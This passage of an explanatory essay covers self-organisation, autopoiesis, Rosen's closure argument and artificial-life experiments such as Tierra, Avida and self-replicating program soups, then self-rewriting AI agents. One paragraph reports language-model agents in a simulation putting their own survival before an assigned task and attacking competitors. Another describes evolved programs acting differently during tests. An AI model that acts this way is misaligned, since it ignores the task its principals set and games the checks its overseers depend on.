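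Even then, a system can be ordered without having improved. The agent in the last row, for example, is perfectly ordered and solves nothing. In the discussion after his lecture, von Foerster warned that a system that freezes into one state can no longer adapt, and that the state may be the wrong one.

The result also depends on which differences the observer counts, as Carlos Gershenson and Francis Heylighen show in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* Suppose an agent writes all its repairs in Python, starting half of them from the log and half from a guess. After it rewrites itself, it starts every repair from the log, but writes half of them in Python and half in another language. If we classify the repairs by method, H falls from 1 bit to 0, so the agent has organised itself. If we classify them by language, H rises from 0 to 1 bit, so the agent has become less organised. Anyone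 who calls software self-organising therefore needs to say what has become more orderly.

Shalizi proposes a different measure in *self organization*, based on the amount of information needed to predict a process's future behaviour. A process organises itself if this amount rises over time while the process receives only constant or purely random input. The agent that always gives up would score close to zero, which seems right. But the restriction on inputs makes the measure hard to apply to real coding agents, because they receive structured tasks, test results and instructions from people. Some of their added complexity may come from that input.

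Von Foerster thought the term "self-organising system" was meaningless unless the system drew energy and order from an environment. He imagined a box of small cubes with magnetised faces. Shaking the box supplies only random motion, but cubes stick together when opposite poles meet, and an elaborate structure builds up. He called this "order from noise" and compared it to mutation. An agent that makes random edits and keeps those that pass a test gains order in a similar way. The test plays the role of the magnets, so much of the resulting order depends on whoever wrote the test.

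### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis in the early 1970s to explain what makes a living thing alive. In a cell, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so they can go on reacting. The cell's network of reactions therefore produces its own parts. Maturana and Varela contrasted such systems with allopoietic machines, which produce something other than themselves. A car factory, for example, makes cars, while other companies make its presses and robots.

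Autopoiesis has more to do with staying the same than with changing. Maturana and Varela distinguished between a system's organisation, which is the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, and its structure, which is the particular parts it has at the moment. A cell replaces most of its molecules while its organisation persists. Maturana refused to use the term "self-organisation" because he thought that a thing whose organisation changes has become a different thing. On this view, an agent that redesigns itself completely would be a series of different machines.

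In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a test for autopoiesis. In simplified form, it asks:

1. Does the system have an identifiable boundary?
2. Does it have distinct components?
3. Do the properties of the components determine how they interact and change?
4. Do the boundary's components hold the boundary together through their own interactions?
5. Do processes within the system produce the boundary's components?
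6. Do they produce the other components as well?

A system is autopoietic if the answer to every question is yes. Under the last question, the system can have a permanent component that it does not make, as long as it needs that component to make others.

### The 1974 simulation

The same paper described a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system, in which substrate, catalyst and link particles move around a two-dimensional grid. The catalyst turns two neighbouring substrate particles into one link. Links can bond into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. The ring acts as a membrane, letting substrate through but keeping the catalyst and loose links inside.

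Links also decay at random into substrate, which opens gaps in the membrane. Substrate keeps entering, and the catalyst keeps turning it into new links. If a new link drifts into a gap and bonds there before the catalyst escapes, it repairs the membrane. The membrane therefore depends on the reactions inside it, which in turn need the membrane to keep the catalyst and links together.

For more than twenty years this was the standard example. Then the engineer Barry McMullin tried to reproduce it and found that the published rules did not work. Links inside the membrane bonded to each other and stopped moving, so too few loose links were left to repair the gaps. McMullin and Varela reported in 1997 that the original program had a rule missing from the paper, which stopped loose links from bonding when they were next to the membrane chain. The membrane repaired itself once they restored that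 rule.

The corrected model is the best-known computer example of autopoiesis and was built to illustrate the definition, but it still has a catalyst that nothing in the system produces. It passes the 1974 test because of the exception for permanent components, which looks rather convenient. McMullin later suggested in *Some Remarks on Autocatalysis and Autopoiesis* that even this model should not count as properly autopoietic.

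Randall Beer's *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* examines a simpler candidate for autopoiesis, the glider. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton whose cells are either live or dead, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Its parts change continually while the pattern persists, and each arrangement gives rise to the next. But it has no way to repair damage, and most collisions destroy it.

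### Testing a self-rewriting agent

Dalek is a good agent to test because Xie specifies what belongs to the machine and what the host computer supplies. It passes the first three questions fairly easily. Its boundary encloses specific channels and a runtime, its components include the members and the connections between them, and program code determines how they interact. A mechanism also produces the language model's replies, even though they vary.

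The boundary is more of a problem when we ask what holds it together. In the 1974 model, a ring of links keeps the catalyst from escaping. In Dalek, a channel exists if a record file contains the right entry. Members respect channels when they send messages, but they can also open files or use the network directly, and the machine doesn't record this. Xie describes the boundary as one "of organization and ledger". It defines which actions count as the machine's own but doesn't physically contain them.

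Dalek can rebuild parts of this boundary. Xie stopped a machine, deleted the file behind one of its channels and restarted the machine. It then compared its description with what was there, found that the channel was missing and rebuilt it with the same program and connections. This resembles membrane repair, except that the machine could not start itself.

It can also replace other components. In another experiment, Xie removed the member that handles reproduction, and the next request for an offspring had no effect. The language model then received a specification of what the missing member had to do, but not its old code. It wrote a working replacement of 2,112 characters with a different internal design, and the whole run took four minutes. The machine produced a child, the child produced a grandchild, and both inherited the new member. Xie ran this experiment only once, so it shows that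 such a repair is possible but not how reliable it is.

Everything else comes from outside:

| What Dalek receives | What it does | The nearest equivalent in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's weights, on a remote server | Write new members | Enzymes, nearly all of which the cell makes |
| The Python interpreter and operating system | Carry out every instruction | The laws of physics and chemistry |
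| Hardware and electricity | Store the files and power the computation | Food or sunlight, though the cell builds the structures that use it |
| Tasks, specifications and diagnoses | Determine what to build or repair | Inherited genes and the cell's own regulation |

Needing outside help does not by itself disqualify a system from being autopoietic. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that no known organism builds itself entirely from scratch. Humans need amino acids that they cannot make, and viruses rely on a host for almost all their machinery. On this view, the interpreter plays the same role for the agent that physics plays for an organism.

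The weights are harder to reconcile with autopoiesis. Dalek reaches its model over a network, so the weights are outside its boundary on almost any reading. They could otherwise count as a permanent component, like the catalyst in the 1974 model, because Dalek does not make them and all its writing depends on them. Dalek therefore imports its most important tool, whereas a cell imports materials and makes most of its own tools.

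An even deeper difference is decay. If production stopped, the simulated membrane would fall apart and a cell would die, but a program's files can sit unused on a disk for years and still work normally when someone runs them again. Philosophers in the enactive tradition, which grew out of Varela's work, regard the constant danger of falling apart as essential to life. Daniel Estrada explains in *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) that, in their view, an organism must keep adapting to stay organised, and computers do not "build themselves" in the relevant sense. Dalek repairs itself when something breaks, but it doesn't have to keep producing itself to exist.

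So Dalek is probably not autopoietic in the 1974 sense. It has some capacity for self-production, mainly of its own program code.

### Looser definitions

Software is more likely to qualify under a less demanding definition. *Conscious enactive computation* discusses the philosopher Mario Villalobos's argument that even a Turing machine can determine its own behaviour in Maturana's sense. He starts with a thermostat, which changes the temperature of a house and then responds to the new temperature. A Turing machine likewise writes symbols on a tape and later responds to them. If we treat the tape as part of the machine, rather than as a channel for input and output, this feedback loop lies entirely within the machine. The argument seems right about control, but the machine does not produce its tape or the head that reads it, so it does not produce itself.

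The requirement for a spatial boundary is also open to question. Chrystopher Nehaniv and a colleague at the University of Waterloo examined it by simulating a branching structure in three dimensions. If a self-producing system doesn't need such a boundary, Dalek's weak one matters less, but its imported weights and lack of decay still count against calling it autopoietic.

Hintze thinks language models "come close" to autopoiesis because they already write code and data that people use to train and run language models. Each model is also bounded, as a file on a machine, although it doesn't build that boundary. His first point shifts the self from a particular model to language models in general, together with the companies that train them. A car factory would also look autopoietic if its suppliers, workers, power stations and customers were counted as part of it. An AI company with its chip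 suppliers and staff may well come closer to producing itself than any program does, but people do much of the producing and the software is only a component.

*OpenLife* (2026) compares language-model agents with earlier work on artificial life and treats lifelike autonomy as a matter of degree. The more a system's own activity helps to keep it going, the more autonomy it has. This is probably a better way to compare agents than a yes-or-no test. An agent that can restart itself has a little of this autonomy, and one that could also earn the money for its own computing would have more. *OpenLife* notes that agents increasingly have access to payment systems.

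Behaviour that looks like self-preservation is weaker evidence. *OpenLife* cites an experiment by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which language-model agents lived in a simulated world with scarce resources. Some put their own survival before an assigned task and attacked competitors. This behaviour could keep simulated characters alive, but it did nothing to maintain the weights or computers that the agents ran on.

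Other writers use "autopoietic" for almost any program that produces programs. Wiedermann's autopoietic automata, for example, write programs for their offspring but have no membrane to maintain, so "self-reproducing" would describe them better.

### Software with a part that looks after it

Autopoiesis has also served as a design idea. In 2006, Gabriel and Goldman of Sun Microsystems proposed in *Conscientious Software* that a program be divided into an allopoietic part that does the user's work and an autopoietic part that keeps the program healthy. They complained that companies ship software like a finished factory product. Once installed, they argued, it doesn't respond to its surroundings, and users can only hope that the next release fixes its faults.

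In their proposal, a program would contain its entire source code and its tests. It would keep testing itself while in use, repair errors and protect itself from faulty updates. Installation would never end, because the program would keep adapting as the user's habits and other software changed. A newly installed browser, for instance, might detect that its user prefers Adobe products and select Adobe's PDF viewer. Users could completely undo any such change.

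Gabriel and Goldman suggested that the autopoietic part would need a different kind of programming language. It might have no arithmetic, only ways to express when to create or remove a component, where to run it, when to test it and which components may interact. They argued that errors are unavoidable, partly because specifications are always incomplete and often wrong. A program therefore needs a way to detect and correct them.

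Gabriel and Goldman's design is a sensible plan for reliable software, but calling it "autopoietic" overstates what it does. The caretaker maintains the rest of the software without necessarily producing it, and something still has to maintain the caretaker. A cell has no such division, because the enzymes that do its ordinary work belong to the same network that makes new enzymes. The design looks more like Ashby's pair of coupled machines, in which one part reorganises the other.

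Dalek illustrates the difficulty. Every change to its structure must pass through one particular member. That member can install its own successor, but if it fails first, Xie explains, no repair request can get in, and a replacement can't be installed without the failed member.

### Rosen's claim that closure cannot be computed

The question of who maintains the maintainer was also central for Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, who concluded that no computer could fully model an organism. Let f be an organism's metabolism, which turns materials a into products b. Its enzymes wear out, so a repair process Φ must use the products to make f again. Repair wears out too, so a further process β must make Φ:

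f(a) = b

Φ(b) = f

β(f) = Φ

This seems to require another process to make β, then another to make that one, and so on forever. Rosen avoided the regress by finding β among the products the organism already has. If only one possible repair process, Φ, could turn b into f, then b and f together determine Φ, so b can do the job of β. Whatever makes each working part of the organism is then itself inside the organism. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation".

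In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that this circle cannot be broken down into the separate steps of an algorithm, so some models of an organism cannot run on any Turing machine. Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a subset of Rosen's systems. If both arguments are correct, a computer cannot completely simulate an autopoietic system.

The circle alone does not prove this, however. A quine also seems to require an infinite regress until one sees how it works. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which a function can take other functions, or itself, as input, and showed that it could be computed. In a trivial solution, a, b, f, Φ and β are all the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Given itself, it returns itself, so all three equations hold. This solution is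 nothing like an organism, but it shows that a computer can satisfy the equations alone.

Chu and Ho (2006) concluded that Rosen's proof failed. The mathematical biologist A. H. Louie replied that they had misunderstood Rosen's definitions. Rosen's defenders can also say, correctly, that solving an equation is different from having a metabolism. This distinguishes a model from the thing it models, but it does not show that the model cannot be computed.

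If Rosen's claim that computers cannot fully model organisms were proved, it would mean only that self-rewriting software, which runs on a computer, is not an organism in his sense. It would set no new limit on how well a program can edit its own code.

### Whether metabolism is required

The British philosopher Margaret Boden asked in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* whether a purely virtual creature could be alive. Proponents of "strong A-Life" (artificial life) believe that it could. Boden thought life required metabolism, but distinguished three senses of the word.

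In the weakest sense, metabolism is just dependence on energy. Every running program qualifies, because computers use electricity. A stricter sense requires a creature to power its activities from its own supply of energy. A robot that stores charge and returns to a charger when it runs low might meet this standard. A coding agent with a spending limit similarly has a limited budget, but the data centre manages the energy.

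The strongest sense requires a body that uses energy to build and maintain itself through many interlocking chemical processes. Boden compares this with autopoiesis but does not consider them identical. By either standard, scientists could create artificial life from chemicals, but a program could not be alive.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether the components of an autopoietic system must be physical. The 1974 paper used particles on a simulated grid to illustrate autopoiesis, which suggests that the relations between components matter more than their material. Boden argues that the particles only represent production, while the computer does the physical work. An agent that rewrites its files does more than represent production, since it produces a real file that will run. But the file is a pattern on a disk that the agent did not make, so the agent would still fail Boden's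 strongest test.

### Maintenance, reproduction and improvement

Descriptions of self-rewriting software often conflate three abilities that can occur separately. Self-maintenance keeps a system working, or repairs it after damage. Self-reproduction makes another system of the same kind. Self-improvement makes a system better by some standard.

A mule maintains itself but usually cannot reproduce. The 1974 membrane also repairs itself without making a second one. Quines reproduce their text but cannot repair a damaged character. Hintze built a small language model that only produces the code and data for training another model like itself, and it cannot repair itself. A coding agent may improve its tools for weeks while relying on a person to restart it after every crash.

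These abilities can also conflict. When Dalek starts, it compares its actual structure with its description and rebuilds whatever is missing. Xie defines any mismatch between the two as damage, so an improvement that isn't recorded in the description counts as damage, even if it works well. For an improvement to last, an agent has to change the description as well. Because repairs follow the description, a mistake in it can survive every repair.

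Reproduction can also hinder improvement. As Hintze observes, a model that reproduces by copying its weights file makes perfect copies, so its descendants have no inherited differences for selection to act on. But if copying introduces too many errors, most offspring will fail.

Reproduction can keep a lineage going even when its members are poor at maintaining themselves. Xie describes a message that crashes Dalek whenever the machine tries to process it. The message stays in the records as unfinished work, so Dalek crashes again after every restart, and a neighbouring machine that keeps restarting it cannot help. The individual is beyond repair, but its offspring start with empty records and can keep running. Such a lineage can also evolve without any of its members being autopoietic, as viruses have for a very long time.

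## Do self-copying programs appear and evolve without a designer?

Self-copying programs evolve readily once they exist, and in several simulated worlds they also appear from random code. But people still choose each world's programming language, amount of memory and rules for running code, and these choices strongly affect what can evolve. In most of these worlds, evolution produces fewer new forms after an initial burst.

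The experiments belong to artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, machines and chemicals. In some, a researcher writes the first self-replicator (a program that makes working copies of itself). Others start with random code to see whether one will appear.

### Tierra

Tierra starts with one hand-written program that copies itself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) compares the system to an ecosystem in which processor time corresponds to energy and memory to space. The memory, or "soup", holds 60,000 instructions, and each program has its own block. Other programs can read and run the code in that block but cannot write to it. The system gives every program short turns on the processor. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts deleting programs, usually the oldest first, but it deletes programs sooner if their instructions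 often fail.

Variation comes from random errors. The system flips about one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions programs execute, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy. Instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, for example by adding two to a number instead of one.

Most random changes to ordinary machine code break it. Ray therefore gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, with no numerical addresses. To jump elsewhere, a program supplies a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the processor searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, in which the 0s and 1s are swapped. This lets code move or change length without breaking every jump. Tierra runs on a simulated computer, partly because Ray worried that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

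The original program, or ancestor, has 80 instructions. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. It then calls a routine that copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. The new program receives its own share of processor time.

A single flipped bit can lead to a parasite. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error changes 1100 to 1110, the program finds its "end" too early, calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. The offspring has no copying routine, but when it calls one, the processor searches the surrounding memory and may find the routine in a neighbouring program. The parasite can then reproduce by running its neighbour's code. It cannot survive without hosts, but it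 is shorter, so it takes less time to copy. Parasite and host populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

Defences against parasites also evolved. Programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could overcome them. Some hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite's processor time then went into copying the hyper-parasite, which drove the parasites to extinction. Some later programs shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to pass control back to them. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" occupied the space between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

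Ray designed none of these strategies, but he chose the search rule that lets one program run another's code, which this kind of parasitism requires.

### Avida

Avida also starts with a hand-written self-replicator, but it rewards programs for doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability can arise through small random changes. The ancestor program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each population began with 3,600 copies of it on a grid, and each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour. Each copied instruction had about a 1 in 400 chance of changing, and each new program had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one.

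Programs could speed themselves up by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction in the language was NAND, which outputs 0 when both input bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. A function that needed at least n NAND operations multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ. The easiest functions doubled it, while EQU, which needs five, multiplied it by 32.

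After a period equal to about 16,000 generations of the ancestor, 23 of 50 populations could perform EQU. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and none of them evolved it. These populations tested more programs than the first 50 did, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million, but they failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could develop. No single simpler function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

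A lineage can pass through harmful mutations on its way to EQU. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage through every mutation from the ancestor. EQU appeared at the 111th change and initially depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The change just before it had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful change, EQU disappeared too, so a rule that rejected every temporary loss would have blocked this route.

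Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's theory, but it gives less support to the idea that programs can evolve without a designer, because the researchers chose all nine functions and set their rewards.

### Worlds that start with random code

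The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli experimented with self-reproducing patterns of numbers as early as 1953. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later attempts to obtain self-replicators without writing one. In Coreworld, from 1990, many programs ran in a shared memory and used up a local supply of energy with each instruction. A pair of instructions that copied code and started a new process often took over. When the researchers added a more complex working self-replicator, it did not take over, and mutations caused by its copying mechanism eventually drove it extinct.

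Walter Fontana's "Turing gas", from the same period, used mathematical functions that take other functions as input. When functions f and g meet, the simulation applies f to g and adds the result:

f + g → f + g + f(g)

Fontana's gas then removes one function to keep the total constant. Suppose that f(g) = h, g(h) = f and h(f) = g. None of the three copies itself, but together they produce the whole group. Chemists call a group an autocatalytic set when its members help speed up one another's production in a closed loop. Fontana's gas sometimes formed these sets, but it also often filled up with the identity function, which returns itself when applied to itself. Some of Fontana's experiments banned this trivial self-replicator.

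### The 2024 soup

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether self-replicators would appear among programs that could rewrite one another. They used BFF, an extended version of a deliberately tiny programming language. A BFF program can move two pointers, increase or decrease a value, copy a value from one pointer to the other, and run loops. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so about 96 per cent of random bytes do nothing when executed.

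The standard experiment worked as follows:

1. Fill a soup with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes.
2. Pair programs at random and join each pair into a 128-byte program.
3. Run the joined program, which can overwrite any part of itself, until it stops or reaches a fixed limit.
4. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Repeat for thousands of rounds, called epochs, while changing a small fraction of the bytes at random.

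The simulation did not score programs or select among them. A program could spread only by causing its own bytes to appear in its partner's half. In one self-replicator that arose, a short loop moved one pointer forwards through the program and another backwards through the partner, copying a byte at each step. The resulting copy was reversed, but it still worked because the program's working code read the same in both directions.

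Self-replicators were hard to find directly in the soup because a program might copy itself imperfectly or depend on other programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead looked for takeovers by self-replicators, using a measure they call high-order entropy. This is the entropy of the soup's individual bytes minus the soup's compressed size in bits per byte. A random soup has about 8 bits of entropy per byte and cannot be compressed, so its score is near 0. If every program is a copy of one program with 64 different byte values, the bytes still have 6 bits of entropy, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6.

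Self-replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Several control experiments examined where they came from:

- Runs of only 128 epochs, which gave any self-replicator in the starting soup a chance to spread, had 3 takeovers in 1,000.
- Adding one hand-written self-replicator to the soup raised the takeover rate in 128 epochs to 22 per cent.
- Removing random mutation from the full-length runs left the takeover rate about the same.
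- Removing mutation and also fixing the sequence of pairings raised the rate to about 50 per cent.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starting code or random mutation. The controls show that mutation is unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence of how efficiently interaction produces self-replicators, because the measure detected only those that spread widely.

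*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes a close parallel between BFF and Barricelli's number patterns, since self-replicators arose in both from local rules rather than a design. It also points out that the BFF interpreter stays fixed, as the Python interpreter did in Dalek.

### Finding a self-replicator and spreading it

In July 2026 a Google team that included some of the original researchers revised this interpretation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that can test a single program. The detector places the program next to 64 random bytes, runs the pair, and puts the second half of the result next to new random bytes, repeating this for five generations. It runs the whole test nine times and counts the program as a self-replicator if at least 48 of the 64 byte positions end up consistent across several of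 these trials.

The team used this detector to compare the interacting soup with generating programs at random. They counted each interaction as two programs tested, because it could change both.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before finding a self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, with byte frequencies measured in the soup | 1.7 million |
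| Random programs, with a 50 per cent chance that each byte is an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the programs are 64 bytes long. It makes it easier to place the two pointers at the same position in both programs, so that the copy lines up. Generating programs this way needed about 53 times fewer tests than the soup. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which is closer to the ratio if each interaction counts once.)

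Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for self-replicators. The table supports this, though the comparison somewhat favours random generation, which replaces every byte each time. Before a takeover, an interaction in the soup changes only about 1 or 2 per cent of the bytes. The team therefore also tested random mutation at similar rates. Mutating 1 per cent of the bytes, with all values equally likely, took 440 million tests, almost 90 times as many as the soup. With the best set of byte frequencies, it took about 1 million.

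Interaction does much better than uninformed mutation, but mutation with well-chosen byte frequencies does better still. Choosing those frequencies required a little knowledge of the language. Giving each byte a 50 per cent chance of being an instruction has much the same effect as designing a language in which half the byte values are instructions. This suggests that the language matters at least as much as the search method.

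The team also tested whether self-replicators could arise only from pieces that earlier programs had copied and combined. They cancelled interactions that joined copied pieces in increasingly complex ways. Self-replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed any copying. The limits did stop them from taking over the soup, because a self-replicator can spread only by interacting with other programs and writing its code into them.

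How far a self-replicator spreads also depends on whether the rules allow changes to be reversed. Overwriting a program in these soups destroys it, whereas chemical reactions can often run in reverse. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (Fischbacher, 2025) describes a hypothetical mixture of two mirror-image molecules that each help make copies of themselves from the same ingredients. If both can also break apart, the more common one breaks apart at a higher total rate, and the mixture settles into equal amounts of each. A faster self-copier therefore does not always drive out its rivals. Fischbacher also doubts that the BFF rules resemble real chemistry, because BFF loops search backwards for a matching bracket, which a simple molecule could hardly do.

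### Languages in which none appear

A programming language can support self-replicators without being likely to produce them. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, it can carry out any computation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a hand-written self-replicator often took over a pool of SUBLEQ programs quickly, but none arose from random code even after billions of executions.

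Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that self-replicators probably did not arise in SUBLEQ because the programs would have to be too long. The shortest one the team could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Random bytes have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of matching a particular 4-byte sequence and about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of matching a particular 25-byte sequence. The odds of a self-replicator appearing are better than this because many different sequences may work, but they still fall steeply as the required length increases. The results from a version of the Forth language that allowed a one-byte self-replicator also fit this explanation, since self-replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. The team expects that other factors matter too.

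Cotler and colleagues used a cellular automaton to show that the ability to run any computation does not guarantee that non-trivial self-replicators can exist. Their automaton meets the weaker of two conditions they distinguish, which is that a limited region can act as a general-purpose computer. The stronger condition, which does guarantee self-replicators, is that the whole grid can simulate any other automaton with the same number of dimensions. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two cell states, meets the weaker condition, but nobody knows whether it supports self-replication.

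### Evolving copying and problem-solving together

Programs in the BFF soup had nothing to do except spread. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added mathematical tasks to a soup of 524,288 random programs, each with 32 bytes of code for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The researchers divided the soup into 32 niches and gave each a different polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers for three test inputs became more likely to interact with another program. The researchers did not copy it, however, so it could spread only if its code also copied itself.

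Self-replication and task-solving both evolved, although they competed for space at first. The earliest self-replicators used a long chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later self-replicators used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. These compact self-replicators also took over when there were no tasks to solve, probably because they survived mutations better, but they took longer to do so.

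Removing the block-copying instructions did not stop this change. Programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time instead. Without tasks, the loop had not fully replaced the long chains after ten million epochs.

Cicala and colleagues also made a successful program less likely to interact if it took many steps to solve its task. In a minority of runs, programs then evolved to behave differently during the test. The test put its input, which was usually not zero, in a part of the processor that always started at zero in interactions. These programs stopped early only when they found a non-zero value there, which saved steps during the test without interrupting their own copying.

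Making programs evolve their own copying method did not make them better at the tasks. Programs solved more of the harder polynomials when the researchers built copying into the system, because they could then use all 32 bytes for calculation. However, programs that evolved their own copying method reached the same solutions by more varied evolutionary routes.

### Why evolution settles down

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of things. Ray considered it essential to life and thought Tierra showed it, but his longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, suggest a more limited result. For long periods, most programs were about 80 instructions long. Then, within 1 or 2 million executed instructions, populations moved to lengths of about 400 to 800. After that, long stable periods alternated with bursts of change, but Ray had not seen the populations settle at substantially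 greater or smaller lengths.

A count of new variants can be misleading. Ray's programs came in more than 29,000 distinct versions, but many of them probably did much the same thing. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed a stricter test. It records how long each component of a population, such as a gene, remains in use and compares this with a "shadow" simulation in which survival is random. Components that last longer than chance would explain count as adaptations. If significant new adaptations keep accumulating, the evolution is classed as unbounded. The result still depends on what the researcher counts as a component.

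*Evolution of biological complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) measures the information that a program's code stores about its environment. In a language with 26 instructions, a position stores log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, if only one instruction works there, and nothing if any instruction does. An unchanging environment contains a limited amount of useful information, so this kind of complexity should eventually level off. Avida has such a limit built in, because a program that performs all nine functions gains no further reward from new ones.

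Too little searching is a poor explanation for the failures researchers have studied most closely. The Avida populations that never evolved EQU had tested more programs than the populations that evolved it. Cicala and colleagues also gave isolated populations, each 32 times the size of a niche, a single task each. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

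Intermediate steps helped much more. In the system of connected niches, 5 per cent of interactions were with a program drawn from the whole soup, so code that solved an easy polynomial could reach a niche with a harder one. With no mixing, the niches solved nothing harder than linear formulas. They also did worse on the harder tasks when half of all interactions drew on the whole soup. Some separation seems to help because it preserves different partial solutions. Parasites can also preserve variety. When Ray ran self-replicating programs of 20 different lengths together without mutation, 8 lengths survived. With a parasite present, 16 survived, including the parasite.

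Copying errors limit how large programs can grow. At one error per 1,000 instructions, about 92 per cent of copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, compared with about 25 per cent for a 1,400-instruction program. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their most common program length rose from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray, who hadn't lowered the error rate as the programs grew, suspected that copying errors were the cause. Another population died abruptly when he raised the rate, which supports his explanation, although he did not report a controlled test.

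Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that having only 32 bytes of memory also limits how complex a solution can become. But with 64 niches instead of 32, programs of the same length evolved to calculate polynomials up to the sixth power, so the original system had not reached that limit.

In 1961, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask suggested how evolution might continue without a designer constantly adding new goals. As Taylor and Dorin explain, he thought evolving machines could increasingly become one another's environment, so that each advance would create new problems for the rest. Tierra's parasites and defences fit this idea well, but Tierra still had long periods of stability.

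### Language models that write the competitors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with a language model as the source of variation. Its programs, called warriors, fought in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs share one memory and try to make each other crash. The points in each battle are spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment split them. A battle between two warriors has 2 points, so if one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

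The language model wrote new warriors and edited existing ones. A separate program ran the battles and kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, such as those that started many processes or spread through a lot of memory. Warriors could copy themselves within a battle, but copying did not make them parents of later warriors. The experiment therefore tested evolution in which an outside score decides what is kept, as in breeding, rather than evolution among programs that reproduce themselves.

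Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat, on average, only 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of those designs, but a typical one beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. Most had become specialists against a single opponent.

To create an arms race, the researchers made each new warrior compete against all the previous champions in its lineage. Across 96 runs, later champions did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, even though their code remained just as varied. The trend was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Change within each run also slowed, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share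 of the opposition.

The language model's role was fairly limited because it had no record of how the program it was editing had lost. It received a manual for the game, the program, and an instruction to improve it, so its edits could draw on general knowledge of code but not on faults that a particular battle had revealed.

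## How do today's AI agents rewrite their own code, and what do they gain?

Today's self-rewriting agents mostly change their own scaffolds and leave the foundation model's weights frozen. In several experiments, this has more than doubled a deliberately simple starting agent's score on a coding benchmark. Unlike the language model that edited Core War programs, many of these agents use a record of how they failed.

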